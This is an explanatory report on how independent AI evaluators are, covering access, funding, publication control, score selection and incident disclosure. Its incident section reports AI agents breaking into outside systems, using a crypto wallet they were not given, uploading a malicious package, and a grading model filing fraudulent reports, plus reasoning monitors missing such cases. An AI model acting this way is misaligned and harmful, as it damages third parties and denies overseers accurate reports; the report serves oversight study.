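# How independent are the organisations that evaluate AI systems?

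## What AI evaluators do and what makes one independent

AI evaluation is the structured testing or review of an AI system to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, customers to decide whether to buy it, and governments to write rules for it. AI developers do much of this testing themselves. Non-profits, government institutes, universities and journalists also do some, on terms that vary widely. A few work inside the company's offices under an agreement, while others have only an ordinary customer account. These terms affect what evaluators can find and what they can tell others.

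Most of the dispute over independence concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its scores across a wide range of capability tests are no more than twelve months behind the best available. A model can therefore drop out of the frontier without changing. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model or significantly extends what one can do, so a bank that builds a customer service tool on somebody else's model does not count.

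### From a test to a published claim

Evaluators look at capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and company practices. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. A tendency (researchers often say "propensity") is what a model does when it has several options, such as whether it reports a failed task honestly or covers the failure up. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use or harmful behaviour, and testing them mostly means trying to get around them. Company practices include whether staff read alerts from monitoring systems and how well the company guards a model against theft.

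METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI models, assessed whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) inside four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers what harmful actions the agents could take, which is all a capability test alone would have measured. Motive covers whether they might try, and opportunity covers whether they could succeed given the safeguards.

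*Audit Cards* (2025) divides the evaluation process into three stages: designing the test, running it and publishing the results. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network. At the design stage, the evaluator might pick a hundred hacking tasks, define success and set how many attempts the model gets. Each choice affects the result. A model that solves 40 of the tasks in one try might solve 60 with ten tries and better tools.

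To run the test, the evaluator needs access to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations so far have been run on checkpoints through an API. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from a particular point in its training, and an API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Scoring is often automatic. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes tests in which no person directly judges the individual answers and a second language model often marks them.

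An evaluation produces a number, which somebody has to turn into a claim such as "this model gives little help to criminals". Whether a score of 40 out of 100 supports that claim depends on how closely the tasks resemble real attacks, and on whether the checkpoint tested matches the version that customers will use. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that a published evaluation let readers judge its quality and limits and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. But Brundage and colleagues observe that the information made public rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

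Even a good evaluation report goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that each finding apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, with a new review whenever the developer releases an update.

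### The kinds of evaluator

The developer's own team usually tests a model first. The developer then publishes some of the results in a system card, the document released with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card is a self-report, even where it quotes outside testers.

An invited evaluator is an outside organisation that does tests or reviews with the developer's agreement. Examples include METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says one reason to invite outsiders is that they can confirm safety claims, and others are that they can add independence of method and supply expertise the company lacks. Some invited evaluators now also do embedded assessments, working inside a developer with access like its own staff's.

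Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are state bodies that test AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has nine countries and the European Union as members. Consortia are groups of organisations that pool methods, standards or testing. The AI Evaluator Forum is a consortium of evaluators, and the Frontier Model Forum is a consortium of developers. Journalists, academics and campaigners also sometimes test public AI products without asking the company for permission.

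### Four questions about independence

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. For an AI evaluator, the most important such organisation is the developer. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely dictate what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results, because they hold the models, data and logs that an evaluation requires. To judge an evaluator's independence, it helps to ask who chooses and pays it, who sets its access and scope, who controls publication, and who can act on the findings.

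A company that picks its own evaluator can also drop, and stop paying, one that embarrasses it. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what makes evaluators inside frontier companies credible. Its conditions include that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or offer payment that depends on what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out evaluators holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Companies can also support evaluators in kind. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant quantities of free tokens, the units in which those companies meter the use of their models.

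An evaluator may be free to design any test it likes but still rely on someone else for the means to run it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure (the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it). They studied the documents of twelve African evaluation projects and found that design authority without infrastructure authority never gave more than partial independence. The sample is small, but whoever supplies the access can clearly narrow, delay or end it, and that may be a cloud provider as well as the developer.

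Even when the testing is sound, a contract may let the developer approve the report's text, cut passages or keep the whole evaluation secret. Some of this is justified, since a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But a company can use the same right to cut a passage that is merely embarrassing, and readers of the published report often can't tell which reason applied.

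The power to act on findings fits the ISO/IEC definition less neatly, since an evaluator can be free of others' control without having power over anyone. It belongs here because an evaluator that can only report a bad result to the developer relies on the developer to act on it, unlike a regulator that can order a change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

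Adan and colleagues use a wider definition than ISO/IEC's. They ask that evaluators exercise their own judgement and report without undue influence, but also that they be able to run and repeat tests and be stable enough as institutions to keep doing so. A poorly funded group that publishes whatever it likes would meet the ISO/IEC definition but not theirs. The narrower definition has the advantage of distinguishing a lack of money or skill from a lack of freedom, which needs a different remedy.

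### Access, competence and neutrality

Evaluators that are more independent of a company often have less access to its systems. Suppose a university laboratory funded by a public grant tests a chatbot through the company's website. The laboratory can publish its results even if the company objects, but it cannot see the more powerful model that the company uses only internally, so it misses the larger risk. Brundage and colleagues make the general point that a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility because of its conflict of interest, while third parties may have no such conflict but may lack the access needed to assess the risk.

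Competence is separate from independence and access. An accounting firm with no stake in a developer might get full access, run a standard set of safety tests and give the model a clean result, without realising that the model behaves differently when its surroundings look like a test. Anthropic lists expertise alongside independence for this sort of reason, and counts understanding how evaluations can go wrong as part of that expertise. The worry also applies to established evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the field's independence.

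Neutrality means not favouring one result. A campaign group that wants a ban on AI companions for children could be funded by small donations and have no obligations to any developer, yet choose the twenty prompts most likely to produce something shocking. It would be independent but not neutral. ISO/IEC calls this second quality "impartiality" and defines it separately from independence, as objectivity about the outcome.

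*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties are little evidence that a developer controls an evaluator, but they may affect which risks the evaluator tests for and how it interprets ambiguous results. Publishing a method that others can check is a better defence against that charge than showing that the evaluator has no financial conflicts of interest.

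### First, second and third parties

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the product, or from an outside consultant acting on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, a consumer group or a regulator that protects consumers. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Developers and legislators often use "third-party" more loosely, to mean any independent evaluation.

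People who write about AI use other definitions, and they don't all use the same ones. NIST, the US standards agency, treats government as a fourth kind of assessor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties if the company has not hired them, and calls an auditor the company has hired "external". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes hired contractors as second parties and defines a third party as having no contractual relationship with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reports that some people call paid consultants third parties, while others would not count them as external oversight because of how they earn their money.

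The same evaluator can therefore fall into different categories under different definitions. For example, a non-profit that tests a model free of charge under a confidentiality agreement is a third party under the ISO/IEC definition, provided the developer does not control it and it has no user interest. The definition in *Addressing the regulatory gap* excludes it because it has signed a contract with the developer. Readers can learn very little from the label alone about who paid or who approved the text.

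### Evaluation and audit

The word "audit" is similarly confusing. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing determines a characteristic of something by a set procedure, while an audit determines how far it meets requirements specified beforehand. "The model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks" is an evaluation result. If the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 30, an auditor would check whether it kept that promise, using the evaluation result as one piece of evidence.

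An audit needs a standard and enough access to check the company's account against it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, but a few laws now require audits.

METR's staff tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people concluded that METR was the industry's auditor. In 2024, METR replied in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything", or to be providing meaningful oversight. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations, for reasons that closely match the questions above. Its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. In the GPT-4 case, the testers could not fine-tune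 the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version. A confidentiality agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to disclose its findings outside the companies. And nobody had formally committed to considering the results when deciding on release.

METR's position has since grown stronger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents the *Frontier Risk Report* as the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. The four participating companies had no right to approve the public text. Even so, METR wrote that the exercise was "not designed to provide robust accountability", because any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing.

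### Several scales in place of one line

The terms "self-report", "invited testing" and "adversarial testing" describe different things, although people often place evaluators on a single scale in that order. "Self-report" describes who the evaluator is, "invited" describes whether the developer agreed, and "adversarial" describes how hard the tester tries to make the system fail. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) separates the auditor's relation to the developing team from the auditor's level of access, and there are other distinctions as well.

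| Scale | What it measures | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Ties of employment, ownership or money | The developer's own team | No ties |
| Consent | Whether the developer agreed to the test | The developer commissions it | The developer has no say |
| Access | What the evaluator can see and use | The public product | Employee-level access |
| Publication | Who decides what the public reads | The developer | The evaluator |
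| Consequence | What a bad finding can set off | Nothing binding | An order to change or withdraw the system |
| Method | How hard the tester looks for failures | Checks of ordinary use | Deliberate attack |

An evaluator's position on one scale does not determine its position on another. A certification body can be a third party and still read internal documents, as *Pragmatic auditing* notes. A journalist may have no ties to the company and full control over what is published, yet have no more access than a paying customer. Developers also employ red teams to attack their own models. These teams can be as adversarial as any outsider and have far better access, but what the company publishes about their work is still a self-report.

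## What developers report about their own models

When a company releases a frontier model, the system card is usually the most detailed public account of the model's risks. The company's own staff choose the tests, run them and write up the results, so readers can't accept the card uncritically. It is still important evidence, because the staff know far more about the model than anyone else does.

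### From internal test to system card

Before a company publishes a line such as "the model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks" in a system card, a team there designs the test and runs it, probably more than once, because servers crash and prompts turn out to be badly worded. Someone then decides which runs count, and managers see the results before deciding how much to publish. Readers see only the published line, though a different choice at any earlier step could have changed it.

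Companies have published more about the later steps than the earlier ones. Twelve have safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares them. At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do next. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with or without the group, although the board can reverse it. In the Anthropic framework that the study scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then share their decision with the board and a separate trust that Anthropic set up. At both companies, everyone involved in this process works for the company or sits on a body it created.

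In its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope and results of its testing for major deployments, along with its reasons for going ahead. But none of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A system card's passages about outside testing may therefore have gone through the same internal process as the rest of the card.

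System cards also go out of date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that the cards describe safety metrics "at launch". The company therefore added the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that it updates from time to time. The hub's figures are newer, but OpenAI still runs the tests and chooses which ones to show.

### What only the developer can see

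A developer's report on its own model can draw on more evidence than an outsider's. Only the developer has every checkpoint, the training data, the records of how its staff use the model and the full logs of what the model did. An outsider can see some of this if the developer agrees, but rarely all of it.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for other cases, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, which record a model's reasoning and actions. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Developers' reports can add a lot of evidence of this kind, which a university group with a customer account could not have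 begun to collect.

Anthropic also restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, after editing the evidence they saw, to test whether they would behave differently. It examined the models' internal activity for signs that their written reasoning didn't match it. It also checked training records and found that the faulty reasoning had not become more common during training. The first of these checks needs old checkpoints, the second needs the model's internals, and the third needs the training logs.

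Better evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer, though. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Claude could miss incidents in a similar way when it reviews transcripts of Claude, and an outsider would struggle to detect this without the same transcripts.

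### How selection inflates a score

A developer can publish a misleading score without writing anything false. Test scores depend partly on chance, so a developer that runs a test several times can publish only the highest score.

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 70 on some test. A single run has a standard error of 2 points, meaning that results typically land about 2 points above or below the true score. (A test of 500 questions would have about this much noise if each run used fresh questions.) The company runs each version once, releases the one with the highest score, and prints that score in the system card. The printed score is probably too high, even though the version did get it, because the company chose the version for its high score.

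We can work out by how much. If each run gives the true score μ plus normally distributed noise with standard error σ, and the runs are independent, the expected best of *n* runs is

μ + σ × *c*(*n*), where *c*(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single run's noise, measured in standard errors, falls below *x*. The best run lands at *x* when one of the *n* runs lands there, which gives the factor *n*φ(*x*), and the other *n* − 1 fall below it, which gives the factor Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying by *x* and adding up over all values of *x* gives the best run's average noise. For ten runs, this is about 1.54 standard errors, or 3.1 points in this example.

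| Runs tried | Expected excess of the best run, in standard errors | Excess in points, if the standard error is 2 | Expected published score, if the true score is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 73.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 73.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 74.5 |

A rival model with a true score of 72 would on average look worse than this one if its developer ran the test once and published the result. Most of the benefit of selection comes from the first few tries, so a company can gain from it without testing on a huge scale. If the company ran the winning version again, it should expect a score of 70. If it published the average of all ten runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 points, so reporting honestly would also give a more precise score.

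Selection can lower a score just as easily, which matters more for safety. Suppose the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 68 or more on a test of dangerous skills. A model with a true score of 70 should get them, but there is about an 82% chance that at least one of ten runs scores below 68. If the company wanted to avoid the safeguards, it could publish that run.

In practice, if all the runs use the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the company gains less by selecting the best one. If the versions differ in quality, the one with the highest score is often really better, and choosing it is good engineering. In either case, readers need to know how many runs there were and what happened to the rest, which a single printed score doesn't show.

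### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Outsiders seldom see the runs that a company didn't publish, but they got a partial look through Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each player's strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

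Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' responses about their own identity, to look for unreleased models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Providers did not have to make their private variants public, so they could test many and release only the one that did best.

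The researchers couldn't see how Meta's variants had scored, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

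Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work at Cohere, a company that enters its own models on the leaderboard. They acknowledge this and say they began the study because they suspected that the site was showing one of their models to voters too rarely. Cohere stood to gain from a change in the rules, so the reply from the leaderboard's operators deserves a careful reading.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that the company had a secret policy. LMArena says that it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also argues that the two scores for the identical copies were within the margin of error, and that the bias from selection shrinks as new votes come in after release. It estimates the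 boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero after that.

LMArena is right about the identical copies. The paper gives each score a margin of roughly 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the same noise benefits a company that tests many copies and picks the highest scorer. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high when the company chose it. New votes would then remove the excess, as LMArena argues, though a model that reaches the top of the leaderboard may get press coverage before that happens.

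The paper's larger estimates are weaker. Its summary of findings puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, while its main text puts the gain from testing twenty at about 50. By the formula above, the first figure implies a spread of about 65 points in the variants' scores, and the second a spread of about 27. Both figures come from simulations, not from measurements of what Meta or anyone else gained, and LMArena objects that the authors chose the spread arbitrarily.

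Neither side's calculations settle what happens when the variants really differ. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will find the model that best suits the site's voters, which may be no better at anything else. Testing private variants also gives companies data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of test prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Training on such data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and doesn't represent the live site.

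In its first response, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company actually releases. Willison, a software developer who writes a blog about AI, thought this missed the main point, because the community could have learned from the unpublished scores how well each company was really doing. LMArena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten variants at once, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in. It did not adopt the paper's first recommendation, to publish every score. Although an outside organisation ran the test and thousands of strangers did the judging, the developer still had a large say in which result the public saw.

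### What the documents leave out

Developers also select what to report by leaving out whole subjects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Much of that fall may come from harder questions, since 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power behind its model in 2025, after doing so in 2024.

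Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well through memorisation, and outsiders can't easily check for this without the training data.

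Risk results were scarcer. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, but outsiders could repeat only IBM's. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish fewer risk results because these could help someone to sue, while good capability scores help to sell the model.

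A company can also answer a question without disclosing much. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which sets out the scoring for OpenAI's o3 model, has many examples. When asked how it processes its training data, OpenAI pointed to a line in its system card about "rigorous filtering". The scorers gave no point because the line doesn't specify what OpenAI filtered out or how. OpenAI earned one point on the first 28 questions, which cover training data and computing power, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

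The index measures whether a company discloses something, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is safe or that the disclosures are accurate. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own submissions tended to do better. Only seven did so in 2025, half as many as in 2024. The index covers models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer system cards may be more complete.

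A company can use its system card to report that it followed its own safety framework, but how much that assures readers depends on the framework's wording. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For big decisions like pausing development, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which let them go ahead in almost any circumstances without breaking their word.

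Some of the wording became looser during the study. In an earlier framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" as testing and threat models changed. In the next version, it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, but explained its reasons publicly and at length, so outsiders could dispute them.

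These percentages need some caution because the study comes from SaferAI, whose staff helped write the risk management proposal behind the criteria, and because it scores documents rather than behaviour. A company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Vague wording may also be honest when nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. Even so, outsiders can't check whether a company kept a promise if they can't tell what would count as breaking it.

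### What companies disclose when something goes wrong

Incident disclosures test a company's candour more than system cards do, because they are bad news by definition. OpenAI and Anthropic both published a good deal about incidents in the second half of 2026, and it helps to know what prompted them to do so.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was slower to disclose another episode. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the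 wiki's edit history.

OpenAI said the next day that it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Reuters reported that the company had known for weeks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also conceded it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. Within days, Nolan (2026) published *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

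OpenAI had published the first six reports under its new disclosure framework by 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

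By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers the latest four, all from June. OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, which OpenAI rated "critical", an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

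OpenAI did not name the government website, so outsiders can't ask its operators for their account. Outsiders know more about a breach in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, so it could not investigate before then. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

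Two of the 19 cases also affect how far a company can trust its own test results. In the hospital case, the AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the agent's responses correct and did not consistently flag the intrusion. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Developers rely on such graders because people can't read millions of transcripts. Any error a grader makes enters the company's evidence before a manager chooses what to publish.

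Anthropic's first disclosure followed from OpenAI's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the Hugging Face news led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. The company began the review on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July. An outside contractor had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet although the models' instructions ruled this out. In the case where the model's conduct was most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so the public might never have heard of the incidents if Anthropic had not reported them.

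Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The incident dated from January, but the July review had missed it because its automated search overlooked a batch of runs that also had internet access. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore improved the self-report before METR had published anything.

Anthropic also changed its reassuring explanation of the incidents, though the basic facts in its July post largely held up. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking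 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Outsiders can check parts of these accounts. Anyone could read the wiki's edit history. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can judge that model's reasoning. METR has an initial eight-week agreement that covers further transcripts and interviews with staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. But nobody outside the companies can confirm that 19 is the full number at OpenAI, or that 481 million transcripts contained only four serious cases at Anthropic.

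The two totals count different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's models misbehave about five times as often. Anthropic's four incidents are all intrusions into outside systems, and it left out anything less severe. OpenAI's list includes other kinds of misconduct, such as the grader's false reports. A company that searched less would also have less to disclose. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies found that their incidents had gone further than they first announced.

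A legal duty to report would deal with some of this, though it could not make companies find what they had missed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events, and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

### Google DeepMind on its own pace

Some self-reports concern the company more than any particular model. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress in AI. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing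 power and organisational investment.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes an interview, published on 29 November, with Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind. According to the article, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

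Both statements may be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work while overall progress stays on its old trend, perhaps because each new gain is harder to reach than the last. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview, or the two accounts may use different standards for what counts as a significant effect.

Outsiders can't tell how much of Google DeepMind's speed comes from AI, because the company controls the index, the code records and the judgement about what counts as "steering". They can get some idea of how fast it is moving by counting its releases and testing its public models. To show how much AI contributes, the company would have to publish the index's past values and the tests behind it, and let someone else classify a sample of the code changes.

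## Who pays evaluators and where their staff come from

An outside evaluator can check what a company reports about its own models, but the company often chooses the evaluator and may also pay it. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and pollution inspectors have long worked on similar terms, so there is good evidence about how such arrangements go wrong, but there is much less evidence about AI evaluators.

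### How a paying client gets a softer report

The most obvious pressure on an evaluator comes from repeat business. Suppose a company pays an evaluator for one review a year and renews the contract nine times out of ten. On average, the evaluator can expect nine more years of work (0.9 divided by 0.1). If a harshly worded report permanently cut the chance of renewal to one in two, the evaluator could expect only one more year, a loss of eight years of fees.

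Softening a report rarely requires writing anything false. An evaluator might say it "found no evidence" of deception when its test could hardly have found any, or move a worrying result from the summary to an appendix. The risk for the evaluator is that someone notices. An evaluator that cared only about income would soften a finding when

*F* > *q* × *L*

where *F* is the future income it would lose by reporting plainly, *q* is the chance that someone discovers the softening, and *L* is the income it would lose if they did. Few evaluators are this cynical, but the formula shows what a reform can change. It can reduce *F* by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company, or raise *q* by having someone repeat the measurements.

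Companies can also get a softer report from honest evaluators by choosing the most lenient one. For example, five evaluators might disagree about how many hacking tasks out of 100 a model must solve before its skills become worrying. If the strictest sets the threshold at 20 and the most lenient at 60, a company whose model solves 40 can hire the most lenient and receive a clean report that the evaluator sincerely believes. If other companies do the same, the strict evaluators lose work and may eventually close or relax their standards.

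Evaluators who work with a developer's staff over months get to like some of them and gradually come to see problems as they do. Even imagining a client can affect judgement. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules. This happened with no fee at stake, so a promise to be objective may not be much protection against bias.

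### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of a remedy comes from Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, covering 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

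Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants no longer chose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

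The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment as policy.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. In the formula, random assignment and central payment removed most of *F*, while back-checks raised *q*. The study therefore doesn't prove that changing who pays is enough.

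### What carries over to AI

The lesson that carries over best is about who chooses the evaluator. Donors can pay for evaluations in place of the developer, as METR's donors do, but the developer may still decide which evaluators to let in. OpenAI chose all four organisations in the embedded pilots it announced in November 2026 (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), including those that take no money from it. A system like the Gujarat pool would need an outside body to assign evaluators, and developers would have to accept whoever it sent.

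Random assignment would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and few organisations can examine a training run, so an evaluator drawn at random might be independent but lack the skills to do the evaluation.

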